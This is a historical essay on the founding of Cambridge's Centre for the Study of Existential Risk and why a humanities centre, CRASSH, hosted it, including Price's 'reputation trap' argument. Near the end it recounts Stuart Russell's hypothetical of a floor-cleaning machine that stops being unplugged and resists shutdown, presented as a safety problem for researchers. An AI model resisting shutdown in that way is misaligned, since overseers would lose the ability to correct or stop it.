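# The Founding of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in a Humanities Research Centre

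## How CSER was founded and came to CRASSH, 2011 to 2015

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2012. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In August 2013, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), an older Cambridge centre that runs research across faculties, became CSER's host, giving it an administrative home and logistical support.

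CSER seems at first an odd fit for a humanities research centre, because its founders worried most about biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) and advertised Cambridge as a great scientific university. None of them seems to have explained in public why CSER went to CRASSH, so the reasons have to be inferred from indirect evidence. Much of that evidence is the order of events and how little of CSER existed when CRASSH agreed to host it.

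### The taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011, Price shared a taxi with Tallinn to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. Price was about to move from the University of Sydney to Cambridge to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. At Sydney he was the founding director of the Centre for Time, according to the Australian National University's *Philosophy, AI, and our Responsibility to the Future* (2018). His field was the philosophy of science, and he had no record of work on catastrophes.

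Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was one of the founders of Skype. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), when Price asked him what he did these days, Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from AI more seriously. Hebden's article is the fullest account of the founding, and a friendly one. It draws on conversations with the people involved and was published by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that Tallinn also co-founded.

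Price has told the taxi story more than once, and its best-known line varies. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), his essay for the New York Times, Tallinn rates his chance of dying in an AI accident as high as his chance of dying of heart disease or cancer. In the version Price gave the university's press office two months earlier, Tallinn felt that an AI accident was the more likely cause of death, but only in his pessimistic moments. In both versions, Price was impressed because he had never met anyone from the software business who treated an "intelligence explosion" as a pressing worry. He already knew the idea, which the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965, that a machine clever enough to improve itself might do so faster and faster and leave humans far behind.

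Price also knew Rees, a cosmologist who was Astronomer Royal, a former president of the Royal Society and, until 2012, Master of Trinity College, Cambridge. His book *Our Final Century* (2003) had warned that human technology might bring civilisation down. Long before that, he had been involved with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student and, in the 1980s, with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, according to CSER's (2021) report of an anniversary panel. The report also describes him as persistently urging Cambridge to engage with large policy questions. He focused mainly on biotechnology, while Tallinn focused mainly on AI.

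One founder was worried about AI and had money and a reputation in the industry, while another had scientific standing and wide access within Cambridge. Price thought he could be useful as "a kind of catalyst between these two activists", which describes his role well.

Price's own views were rather milder than Tallinn's. In his essay, he argues that human intelligence is limited by biological accidents, because the brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about a thousand calories a day. Our level of intelligence has hardly changed in thousands of years, and it explains why humans dominate other species. Machines don't have the same limits and may come to do what brains do, only faster and better. Some critics object that nobody can say clearly what intelligence is. Price replies that we should ask what intelligence does, which is to control the environment. A machine that did this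 better than people can would be dangerous even if it never produced any philosophy. This argument shifts the burden of proof onto doubters, who must name something that biology can do and machines never could. It doesn't establish when such machines might arrive, as Price more or less admits, and he says he is no great expert on AI.

### A lecture, a website and a project

Shortly after the conference, Price met Tallinn again in private. Once in Cambridge, Price talked to Rees, and they arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture there. According to Hebden, the visit allowed the three men to meet, and at that meeting they agreed to establish CSER.

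Hebden gives no date for the lecture, but it was probably the one Tallinn gave on 1 February 2012 for the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge body that connects researchers with government. That lecture was in Cambridge, was open to the public, and falls in the right months. If this is the same lecture, the first Cambridge unit involved in CSER's founding was a policy centre, and CRASSH was not yet involved.

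*The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) reports that Tallinn described a staircase on which each step is an agent that controls the Earth's future until something it has made replaces it. The first step was self-replicating genetic material, the second was evolution, which acted on that material, and the third is *Homo sapiens*. Human technology is now replacing evolution as the main force shaping the future, and the next step would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. Tallinn thought ecological catastrophe would be almost inevitable once such a machine could direct its own development. He expected AGI to arrive by accident, through a bug in some program, and cited an estimate that about 300 people in the world might be able to create it. He said only that the probability was above zero, and he wanted regulation to guard against such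 an accident.

Word of the new organisation got out that spring. *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, a two-line notice on LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers had long been interested in AI risk, named CSER. A later thread there, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), dates that notice to April. Price dates CSER's existence, at least online, to the launch of its website in June 2012, so either the site went up a little earlier than he remembered or the notice appeared before it.

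*The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), a Kurzweil Library notice of 29 June, reported that Rees, Price and Tallinn had formed a project of that name and would draw up a prospectus for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in the coming months. The founders' statement, quoted in the notice, gives their aim as a "multidisciplinary research centre" within the university but mentions no faculty, department or host. They write that more scientific investigation is needed, and that they want to steer a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and of its scientific reputation, towards the survival of the species.

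The three founders also agreed less closely than a joint statement suggests. Tallinn told the anniversary panel in 2021 that they had started with three different visions of the centre: a body close to the British government, a body that would raise the profile of the subject around the world, and a place for in-depth academic research. CSER's report of the panel does not match the visions to founders. Tallinn was speaking nearly a decade later, but his account is consistent with the founders having settled on a name and a university well before they settled what the centre would do.

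### The announcement of November 2012

The University of Cambridge made the plan public on 25 November 2012, in a press article headlined "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future". According to its first sentence, a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer had come together "to propose a new centre". Advisers were signing up, and the article described the project as gathering momentum "even in its earliest days". It listed technological dangers from engineered organisms to AI, but most of it was about AI.

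Price used the article to argue for Cambridge as the location. He said that some of these risks sound like science fiction, and that it would be a danger in itself if this kept serious researchers away. He argued that an old and famous scientific university could lend the subject "prominence and academic respectability". He gave no reason to prefer any particular location within the university.

The press covered the centre immediately, with 119 news sources reporting on it within about two days, according to the LessWrong thread. One reader went through sixteen of the stories. Eight carried a picture from the *Terminator* films, eleven mentioned the films in the text, and only New Scientist's made no reference to killer robots.

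The plainest description of CSER's actual state at the time of the headlines comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing in the same thread. He was then project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2005 to 2024, where Nick Bostrom and colleagues studied existential risk and other questions about humanity's prospects. FHI was CSER's closest older counterpart, and would soon lend it staff time and help with grant applications. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the founders had run a deliberate media campaign, with some big names and good support in Cambridge behind them. CSER had published nothing, he explained, because "they don't exist yet in a practical sense". It had founders but no employees, premises or long-term funding, and was still gathering seed funding, the money that pays for setting up a centre before it has research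 grants.

FHI welcomed the project, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, an outsider in close touch with its founders, had no obvious reason to talk it down. Hebden writes that he joined CSER in November 2012, but Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in his comment that same month that he had no official role there.

### What the founders meant by existential risk

Two months after the announcement, Price published the founders' working definition of existential risks in his New York Times essay. They used the term to mean, "roughly, catastrophic risks to our species" that are our fault because they arise from human technologies.

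The general definition depends only on the outcome, so it covers an asteroid as well as an engineered virus. The founders' definition also depends on the cause, and it excludes asteroids. Price knew that impacts and giant eruptions could also wipe people out, but he set them aside on the grounds that scientists had studied them comparatively well and that they were arguably minor beside the technological dangers, about which far less was known. The founders' definition is also vaguer about how bad the outcome has to be. "Catastrophic" might mean extinction or something well short of it, and the definition doesn't mention survivors who have permanently lost their potential.

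Price presents the boundary as a decision about where attention was most lacking. It made the proposed centre's subject human technology and what people do with it, which no single science covers. The centre therefore lacked the obvious home that a centre for asteroids and volcanoes would have had among astronomers and earth scientists, although nobody in 2012 or early 2013 drew any conclusion from that about where to put it.

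### August 2013: a host

Ó hÉigeartaigh described the work of the next nine months in replies to readers under his *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Price and Rees recruited academic advisers, met funders, wrote applications, dealt with the press and negotiated with the university and "the relevant centres within Cambridge". Tallinn supplied the seed funding, made introductions and helped with the website. None of the three could give up his other work, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought doing so would have wasted their influence.

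The placement became public in that post, which the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates to 12 August 2013. CRASSH would host CSER and provide logistical support. Ó hÉigeartaigh would act as manager for the next six to twelve months while keeping his job at FHI. The Centre for Science and Policy would help with policy contacts and might share events. The post presents the arrangement with CRASSH as making CSER's establishment official, but doesn't explain why CRASSH became the host.

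It also wrongly calls the host Cambridge's "new" Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, when CRASSH was by then twelve years old. The University of Cambridge's *Launch of the new Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences* announced its opening on 20 February 2001. CRASSH did have a new building, which may explain the mistake.

### What CRASSH is

Hugh Mellor, a Cambridge philosopher who was then a pro-vice-chancellor of the university, championed the creation of CRASSH. At the launch he said that Cambridge had been very good at attracting outside research funding for the sciences and that he wanted the same for other subjects. They needed an equivalent of the laboratory, a shared place with facilities for visiting scholars and young researchers. The first director, the literary scholar Ian Donaldson, hoped that the centre would break down "artificial barriers"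 between departments, schools and faculties. The university also hoped that scientists would take part, and CRASSH still lists building bridges with scientific subjects among the reasons for its creation.

Mary Jacobus, a later director of CRASSH, recalls in a tribute to Donaldson on its website that his first task was to convince Cambridge academics that they needed such a centre at all. They already had plenty of international visitors but, in her view, lacked occasions to work with people from other faculties and a way to build the large collaborative projects that funders had begun to favour. The model was the Humanities Research Centre in Canberra, which Donaldson had directed for seventeen years. Mellor raised the first money, wrote the centre's ordinances (its formal rules) and found it rooms on Mill Lane that the applied mathematicians were leaving.

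Mellor, who did most to create CRASSH, had also supervised Price's doctoral thesis decades earlier. Nothing on record suggests that this connection played a part in 2013.

A Cambridge faculty is responsible for a subject. It appoints lecturers and professors to permanent posts, teaches students and examines them for degrees, and a newcomer has to fit the subject. CRASSH had no discipline of its own, so it could take in work that did not fit one. Near the end of CRASSH's first decade, Jacobus described its work as visiting fellowships, research groups that graduate students and senior academics ran together, and about twenty conferences a year. People came for a term or for the length of a grant, and many held their main post elsewhere. Price could keep his chair in philosophy and Rees his position in astronomy while both helped to run a centre at CRASSH.

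CRASSH had already hosted work on risk involving scientists before CSER arrived. Jacobus mentions a seminar series on "Modelling Futures: Understanding Risk and Uncertainty" that ran through the academic year 2009–10. It covered finance, health, the environment and policy making, and brought in statisticians, geographers, historians of science and people from the business school. She does not mention extinction, and there is no sign that Price or Rees took part.

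CRASSH changed both its director and its building shortly before CSER arrived. Simon Goldhill, a classicist, succeeded Jacobus in 2011 and was director until 2018, so CRASSH agreed to host CSER around his second year. In early 2012 CRASSH moved from Mill Lane, which Jacobus remembers as cramped and shabby, to the new Alison Richard Building on the Sidgwick Site, where most of the university's humanities and social science departments are. It took a ground-floor wing with an open-plan office. Jacobus had asked for separate rooms, but the head of her school told her she would never get that many.

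### From a host to a staff

CSER was still not a working research centre after it gained a host. On 26 February 2014 the three founders spoke together in Lady Mitchell Hall, also on the Sidgwick Site, at what the South China Morning Post called CSER's first public lecture. The University of Cambridge's event listing, *Existential Risk* (2014), places it in a series of philosophy events. A monthly seminar began in January 2015, according to CRASSH's page of recordings, *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch gave the first talk, on experiments that make dangerous viruses easier to transmit. The same page describes CSER as a centre within CRASSH, managed by Ó hÉigeartaigh, with its own management committee.

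Hiring researchers took longer. In August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to hire a full team the following spring if a large European grant came through, but it did not. In April 2015 Hebden wrote that CSER "isn't really there, at least not as a physical place", and called it a meeting of minds. That was twenty months after CRASSH had agreed to host it, which suggests the hosting had been light. By then CSER had money for three postdoctoral researchers and expected them by the summer.

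CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to its *About us*. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) lists one researcher in that month and eight by August 2016, following grants CSER secured in 2015.

Writers on CSER give different dates for its beginning, and most are defensible. CSER held its tenth-anniversary panel in 2021, counting from the taxi ride in 2011. Price's official biography uses 2012, which is right if founding an institution means agreeing to create it, naming it, recruiting advisers and announcing it. August 2013 is also defensible, because CSER first had an official place in the university then. If a research centre needs researchers, it is more accurate to say that CSER was operating by 2015.

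The gap between 2012 and 2015 matters more than the choice of date in explaining why CSER went to a humanities centre. A department that takes in an existing research group has to find room for its staff and equipment and judge its published work. In August 2013 CSER had no equipment, no published work and no staff of its own. The centre that CRASSH agreed to host consisted of three well-known people with other jobs, a board of advisers, a website, some of Tallinn's money and a part-time manager on loan from Oxford.

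## Why a humanities centre became the host

Price, Goldhill, Ó hÉigeartaigh and CRASSH have all described what CSER or CRASSH was for, but none of them seems to have said why CSER went to CRASSH. The closest thing to an official account is *Expanding the Conversation*, a fundraising brochure for CRASSH's twentieth anniversary, which cites CSER as proof that CRASSH can "ignite and incubate ideas to become independent research centres". The brochure was written after CSER had succeeded, and it gives no reason that a founder might have had in 2013 for choosing CRASSH.

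There are three plausible explanations. CRASSH may have been the easiest place to put a centre that a philosopher was building. The founders may have wanted a respectable academic host for a subject that sounded like science fiction. Or they may have believed that the study of existential risk needed the humanities. Nobody on record holds the first explanation, so it is entirely inference. Price has said repeatedly that CSER was meant to make its subject respectable, and both he and CRASSH have made statements that favour the third explanation. But none of these statements was about the choice of host, so using them to explain it is also inference.

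### Convenience

Someone with a post at Cambridge had to build the centre. Tallinn had no post there, and by 2013 Rees was an emeritus professor and no longer Master of Trinity. That left Price, who had a chair. CSER's *Huw Price* records that he had also directed the Centre for Time at Sydney for ten years. CRASSH was where Cambridge housed such centres for people in the humanities.

The founders needed little from a host beyond somebody to handle money, contracts and rooms, which CRASSH did routinely. By its twentieth anniversary it had hosted almost thirty interdisciplinary research projects and supported 71 research networks. Goldhill describes CRASSH, on the Centre for Science and Policy's *Simon Goldhill* page, as a place where scholars can arrive with "the germ of an idea", try it out in a working group and end up with a large research project. In August 2013 CSER was somewhere between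 the first two of these stages.

CRASSH's director, Simon Goldhill, may also have already had experience with the European Research Council, to which CSER had applied for its first large grant. CRASSH's *Simon Goldhill* records that he directed a council-funded project on the Bible and antiquity in nineteenth-century culture. If the project was under way by 2013, CRASSH's staff knew how to run the kind of grant CSER was hoping for.

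Nobody has given convenience as the reason, but that is weak evidence against it because people rarely say they chose the easiest option. A bigger problem is that convenience could explain almost any host. The explanation is worth testing only if it includes a reason why CRASSH was easier than the other places in Cambridge where CSER might have gone.

### The other possible hosts

There is no record of the founders approaching any other unit as a host. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of negotiations with the relevant Cambridge "centres", which may mean only CRASSH and the Centre for Science and Policy.

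The Computer Laboratory, the university's computer science department, would have put CSER among people able to judge technical claims about AI, which was Tallinn's main worry and the subject of most of the newspaper coverage. But it had no reason to house work on engineered viruses, Rees's main worry, and none of the founders belonged to it. *Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (2013), a flu-tracking forum's repost of CSER's September 2013 list of advisers, has seven people under Cambridge, with one from the Computer Laboratory and none listed under Engineering. The engineering department was also a reasonable candidate, since it had researchers in machine learning and engineers have long experience of studying how complicated systems fail. But it had no founder, and apparently no adviser, to argue for it.

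If the humanities centre was chosen for convenience, the Faculty of Philosophy was the strongest alternative. Price held his chair there, two of the seven Cambridge advisers were philosophers, and FHI had shown in Oxford that a philosophy faculty could house research on existential risk. But in that faculty, CSER would have become a philosophy centre with a secondary interest in risks such as viruses, and Rees and Tallinn would have been outsiders.

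The Centre for Science and Policy is the hardest alternative to dismiss. Its founding director and executive director were both advisers to the project, and it helped CSER in 2013 and afterwards. In interviews that seem to date from 2017, Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for CSER's first large research project, that the centre ran fellowships through which academics met policy makers and industry leaders one to one, and that workshops tended to follow. The role he describes is introducing researchers to people outside academia, and CSER had no researchers to introduce in 2013.

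Tallinn recalled that the founders began with three different visions. A home in the Centre for Science and Policy would have favoured the vision of a body close to the British government. The Computer Laboratory would have favoured AI over biology, and Philosophy would have favoured Price's discipline over everyone else's. At CRASSH, the founders did not have to make any of these choices. This is probably the best argument for the convenience explanation, because it explains why they chose CRASSH in particular and relies only on what they knew at the time.

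### Respectability

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees in the spring of 2012 that people regarded some of the issues CSER would study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important, since serious risks might be going without attention as a result. From then on, Price writes, they thought CSER could act as a "reputational counterweight", using the reputations of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters to pull neglected issues in from the fringes. Price expected that some neglected risks would turn out to deserve their neglect, and he wanted CSER to help find out which.

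A conversation recalled after ten years is weak evidence, especially since Price had by then developed a theory about scientific reputation that the story fits. But he was saying much the same in public in 2012. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui 2012), an Associated Press report published on the day of the announcement, quotes him as saying that people tended to see AI risk as "a flakey concern" and that the founders wanted "to push it forward in the respectable scientific community". In the University of Cambridge article, he called it "an additional danger" if "sociological reasons" kept such risks from serious study. So there is good evidence that respectability was a motive for founding CSER.

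Respectability alone does not explain why CSER was placed in CRASSH, because a building full of classicists and literary scholars is not the obvious place to look for the respectable *scientific* community. An established university unit gives a project official standing, whereas a website with famous backers can look like a campaign. But any Cambridge host would have given CSER the same standing. A more interesting link between respectability and CRASSH comes from Price's theory of how scientific reputations work.

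### The reputation trap

Price's example is cold fusion, which he began following late in 2011, at about the time the plans for CSER were taking shape. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced evidence of nuclear fusion at around room temperature, in a table-top experiment using palladium electrodes loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Most groups that tried to reproduce the result failed, and opinion turned against it within months. According to *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), scientists came to regard the claims as disreputable as well as false.

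In a 2015 essay for the online magazine Aeon, Price described a "reputation trap" that keeps well-regarded scientists away from disreputable claims. Anyone with better evidence can reopen the case for a false claim, but a scientist who even looks at the evidence for a disreputable one with an open mind loses standing. The people who do study such claims already have bad reputations, so nobody listens to their evidence, and the lack of well-regarded supporters looks like another sign that the claims have no merit.

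He thought that the reasoning about cold fusion had become circular. Scientists ignored new positive results because they considered the field pseudoscience, and they considered it pseudoscience because attempts to replicate the original experiment had failed in 1989. But a failure to replicate is always provisional, he argued, so scientists should have examined the newer experiments that claimed to succeed. He added that this circle is hard to break because it is also disreputable to ask whether scientists have dismissed the wrong ideas.

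Price accepts that most fringe ideas are wrong. He also accepts the argument of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, that ordinary research depends on most scientists working within a shared framework and ignoring challenges to it. So he doesn't think reputation traps are always harmful. He objects to them when wrongly dismissing an idea could do far more harm than checking it. Checking a fringe idea that turns out to be mistaken takes a little time and money, whereas wrongly dismissing a warning about a new kind of pandemic could lead to millions of deaths. Price takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas the general principle that the acceptable rate of error depends on the consequences of each kind of error. For example, an emergency room puts up with many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

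A little arithmetic makes the principle clearer. Let p be the probability that the fringe idea is right, L the loss if everyone wrongly ignores it, and c the cost of a proper look. Looking is worthwhile when

pL > c

Suppose that investigating a warning properly costs £1 million and that ignoring a correct warning would cost £1 trillion. Investigating is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is correct is greater than one in a million, so it can be worthwhile even if we think the warning is almost certainly wrong.

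The same arithmetic shows why the principle isn't enough on its own. If L is as large as human extinction, almost any idea passes, including many silly ones, and a small research centre can't look into them all. In the 2015 essay, Price asked whether science could avoid the harmful traps without letting in too many bad ideas, and said he wasn't sure.

Cold fusion is also an awkward example for Price's view. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)*, a sceptical 2015 post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, objected that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion ought to produce, a physical reason for doubt that didn't depend on anybody's reputation. Much of Price's optimism in 2015 rested on Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. After a year-long test, Rossi's backers refused to pay him an $89 million fee, and he sued them and then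 settled. Price attended a demonstration in Stockholm in November 2017 and came away without much confidence in it. In 2019 he lost his bets on Rossi and on a rival company, when three physicists acting as judges decided that neither had shown its effect to be more likely real than not.

Price answers that cold fusion deserved serious investigation even if it probably wasn't real, and that Google had meanwhile funded such an investigation. Google's researchers found no excess heat. His answer defends the principle reasonably well, but it is less reassuring about his judgement of which fringe ideas are promising. A centre that proposes to separate neglected risks from nonsense needs that judgement as well as the principle.

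If a subject's disrepute spreads to those who take it up, researchers in the closest fields have the most to lose. A computer science department that took in CSER would have had to explain itself to other computer scientists and to the bodies that paid for its AI research. A classicist who did the same risked very little, because nobody judges a scholar of Greek tragedy by his views on machine intelligence. On this account, a humanities centre like CRASSH could give CSER a proper university address with less risk to its own reputation than any science department would have faced. Price has not said this about CRASSH, but he was already worrying about flakiness in 2012 and already following cold fusion, so he could have thought of it.

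CSER later turned the idea into research. Its application to the Templeton World Charity Foundation included a subproject on how science treats unconventional warnings, and CSER acknowledged there that far more fringe proposals have failed than have been vindicated. In April 2017 it held a workshop with a Dublin project on expert disagreement. The organisers asked in their description whether they could "engineer a Maverick Room", and the speakers they called mavericks worked on nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. The workshop took place at Trinity College, where Price was a fellow and Rees had been Master.

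### Terminators and transhumanists

The founders had good reason to fear ridicule because they had already faced it. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, collected the headlines of November 2012 and observed that red-eyed robot heads invariably illustrated them. One headline announced a "Terminator centre" at Cambridge and wrongly called it a new faculty. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said that the centre planned "(believe it or not)" to study a robot takeover.

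The coverage also reached people whose respect CSER wanted. *Robot uprising risk to be studied* (Waibel, 2012) relayed the BBC's story to readers of Robohub, a robotics website. A picture of a Terminator appears above the text, although the text lists the centre's subjects as biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change.

The founders were partly responsible for this coverage. They had sought publicity, and the university's article mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey* and compared our prospects with those of gorillas. Publicity of that kind attracts attention but makes a project look less dignified. By the time CRASSH agreed to host CSER, people in any Cambridge department could have seen the headlines and wondered whether they wanted their department to appear in future ones. This fits the respectability explanation, although no one has reported a department giving that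 reason.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later gave a better reason than embarrassment for avoiding the films. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation interviews, he said that a film needs a protagonist and a story, so researchers who start from *The Terminator* consider only a small set of scenarios, which may not be the most realistic ones.

A respectable centre might have wanted to avoid being associated with transhumanism as well as science fiction. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits, and the study of existential risk developed partly among them. Bostrom, who did more than anyone to define the subject, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. When the interviewer asked Price to define transhumanism, he began by saying that he was "not particularly involved in any way in that transhumanist movement".

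He then talked with evident interest about connecting brains to computers. He said it didn't worry him and that people might live richer lives by adding technology to themselves. So he was keeping his distance from the movement but not from its ideas. The remark can't show that distance from transhumanism was a motive in 2013, because he was answering a question some four years after CSER went to CRASSH. There is also some evidence that it wasn't a motive. In his August 2013 update, Ó hÉigeartaigh publicly thanked Luke Muehlhauser, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation focused on the dangers of advanced AI, for his advice and an offer of volunteers. CSER was happy to accept the institute's help, even though it was at least as far from the academic mainstream as anything Price was worried about.

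A more serious objection to the respectability explanation is that a base in a humanities centre may earn little respect from AI researchers, who judge each other by technical results. CRASSH could not vouch for any such results, so it looks like a poor choice of host if the aim was to win those researchers over.

For credibility, the founders relied on Cambridge's name and their advisers rather than on CRASSH's name. One journalist, Whitehead, counted 26 scientists among CSER's supporters in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* and took their calibre as a sign of how seriously people were treating the issue. CSER also went to AI researchers instead of waiting for them to visit a humanities centre. In January 2015 it helped the Future of Life Institute organise a conference for leaders of industrial and academic AI teams, and it later ran workshops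 at the main machine-learning conferences.

The reply defends CSER's strategy, but it weakens the argument that respectability explains why CSER was placed in CRASSH. If the reputation came from Cambridge and the advisers, CRASSH contributed only its place within Cambridge, which every other department shared. Respectability explains well why the founders wanted a university rather than a free-standing institute, and it may explain why a science department would have hesitated. But convenience or subject matter is still needed to explain the choice of CRASSH.

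### Subject matter

One explanation is that CSER's founders chose CRASSH because its stated purpose, bringing together different kinds of scholar, suited the subject. Existential risk belongs to no single science, and it raises questions about value that no science can answer.

Price's description of his own work supports this. He told the interviewer that he was not a specialist in AI or any other scientific field that CSER studied. He called himself an "enabler" and his work "academic engineering", meaning that he built the communities of researchers needed to deal with extreme risks or to make the best of AI. He wanted those communities to be well connected horizontally, between academic disciplines, and vertically, to policy makers in one direction and technology companies in the other.

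Price said years later that CSER had aimed from the beginning at both horizontal and vertical connections. This matches the arrangements of August 2013 rather well, since CRASSH had been making horizontal connections since 2001 and the Centre for Science and Policy offered vertical ones. But Price may have been describing how things had turned out rather than the original aim.

Price also opposed drawing sharp lines between kinds of risk. A virus that might kill hundreds of millions of people raises much the same scientific questions as one that might kill everybody, and the same researchers work on both. A centre that accepted only work on extinction would turn away most of the people it needed. Price wanted researchers to treat existential and merely catastrophic risks together in their daily work, and he counted the extreme consequences of climate change among the related subjects that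 CSER covered. A unit that worked across disciplines was a sensible host for a centre that meant to cover such a range of risks.

Price did see one sharp line in how bad the outcomes would be, though, between killing almost everyone and killing everyone. He borrowed the argument from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. A disease that kills everyone takes more than the two per cent who would survive a disease that kills 98 per cent of humanity, because it also prevents the lives of all the descendants those survivors could have had, perhaps many billions over the centuries. Whether that makes extinction far worse depends on what we owe to people who don't yet exist. Hebden says that CSER is at heart "about ethics", meaning this question.

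AI raises ethical questions too. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that a machine with real autonomy would need some grasp of good and bad behaviour, and that this immediately raises the question of whose morals it should have. People in different parts of the world disagree about morals, and so do philosophers. The new field's methods were also uncertain. CSER's *Towards a New Science of Existential Risk* describes a workshop that Price led at Arizona State University, where participants were to ask "what sort of science can make sense of such questions". Philosophers and historians of science are used to this kind of question, and the Sidgwick Site suited them as well as anywhere.

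CRASSH's view of the humanities would have made CSER welcome. Goldhill wrote that the world's major challenges "cannot be addressed through a single disciplinary approach". According to CRASSH's brochure, science advances "in a vacuum" without economists, historians, ethicists and behavioural scientists, who should take part during the research rather than arrive afterwards to repair the damage. Other CRASSH projects touched on CSER's concerns. One was on the visual record of the third plague pandemic, another was on when experts overreach, and a third, on conspiracy theories, began in 2013, the year CSER arrived.

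However, the humanities don't seem to have been very visible in the field. TORCH's *Alliance*, the page for a podcast from Oxford's humanities research centre, names CSER among the institutions studying existential risk, but describes the study of the subject as having concentrated on contributions from "the sciences, policy, law, economics and politics". TORCH had a reason to find a gap that its podcast could fill. Still, this description would be strange if CSER, a centre hosted by CRASSH, had become known for its humanities research.

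The adviser list of September 2013 is better evidence because it dates from only weeks after CRASSH agreed to be the host. None of the seven Cambridge advisers is listed as a member of CRASSH. If the founders had gone there for the ideas, they would probably have asked someone there for advice. The two philosophers on the list show that the founders wanted help from the humanities, but they got it from Price's own faculty.

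Price illustrated the technical work with an example he credited to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A clever machine told to keep the kitchen floor clean has a reason to stop the dog from pulling out its plug, since it can't clean without power. By the same reasoning, it will resist being switched off. Researchers want a design that pursues the goal without this side effect. Finding one takes mathematics and computer science, and a humanities centre is poorly placed to supervise that work or even to tell a good proof from a bad one. Price himself referred the interviewer to Russell's group for an authoritative answer on technical progress.

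The subject-matter explanation can be defended on the grounds that technical research was only part of the plan. In 2012 there was hardly any academic community for the subject, and Price thought that building one came first. If so, CRASSH suited the early work, and one would expect the technical work to move elsewhere as it grew. A weaker defence is that collaborators elsewhere could supervise the research. The host would then supply rooms and accounts while other people supplied the expertise, which is the convenience explanation again.

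### What each explanation predicts

The founders may well have had all three reasons, and each may have mattered to a different founder. But each reason would lead us to expect something different of CSER once it had staff, money and a research programme.

| If the main reason was | Staff | Money | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Recruits from whatever fields the grants call for; senior people keep their posts elsewhere; few ties to CRASSH's own scholars | From any funder the founders can reach, with CRASSH handling the administration | Follows the founders and funders, and would look much the same under another host |
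| Respectability | Famous scientists in visible roles; researchers with conventional academic records | A strong preference for research councils and established foundations over technology donors | Mainstream risks beside the speculative ones; caution in public about AI |
| Subject matter | Philosophers, historians and social scientists in leading roles, some shared with CRASSH's other projects | Some from funders of the humanities and social sciences | Ethics, expertise and public engagement near the centre; technical AI research done elsewhere |

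Some of these predictions are much more useful than others. Famous scientific advisers are weak evidence, because the founders were recruiting them before CRASSH was involved. Shared staff or joint projects with CRASSH would be strong evidence for the subject-matter explanation, since neither of the other explanations gives any reason to expect them. Tallinn's seed money isn't evidence against the respectability explanation, because a centre with no grants takes what it can get. If CSER kept preferring such money when more conventional funders were willing to pay, that would count against the explanation.

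The presence of philosophers on the staff is the hardest evidence to interpret. They might be there because CRASSH was the host, because a philosopher did the hiring, or because a funder liked philosophy. When Muehlhauser announced CSER on LessWrong in April 2012, he wrote that its output would depend "hugely on who they pick to run the thing" (*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*). If he was right, CSER under Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh would have done much the same work in the Computer Laboratory, and its philosophers reflect Price's influence more than CRASSH's.

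## Who staffed and advised the centre

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first person to run CSER, made up almost all of its staff during its first two years at CRASSH. He has a doctorate in genomics from Trinity College Dublin. CRASSH records that from 2011 to 2015 he led research programmes at FHI, in Oxford's philosophy faculty, and that these included a partnership with the reinsurance industry on modelling catastrophes.

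### A manager on loan

Price approached FHI soon after the November 2012 announcement to ask about applying for grants together, and they submitted their first joint application in January 2013. When CRASSH became the host in August 2013, Ó hÉigeartaigh became acting manager through a buyout, in which FHI was paid for part of his week from Tallinn's seed money and could use it to hire part-time help to cover his usual work. CSER, which had no grants, got an experienced manager without having to find a full salary.

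The buyout fitted the division of work Ó hÉigeartaigh described on LessWrong. He intended to keep Tallinn's work on the website to a minimum. He thought that he and others like him, rather than Price and Rees, should answer emails to the general account, write applications and deal with the university's bureaucracy, leaving the founders free for "making the connections that I can't".

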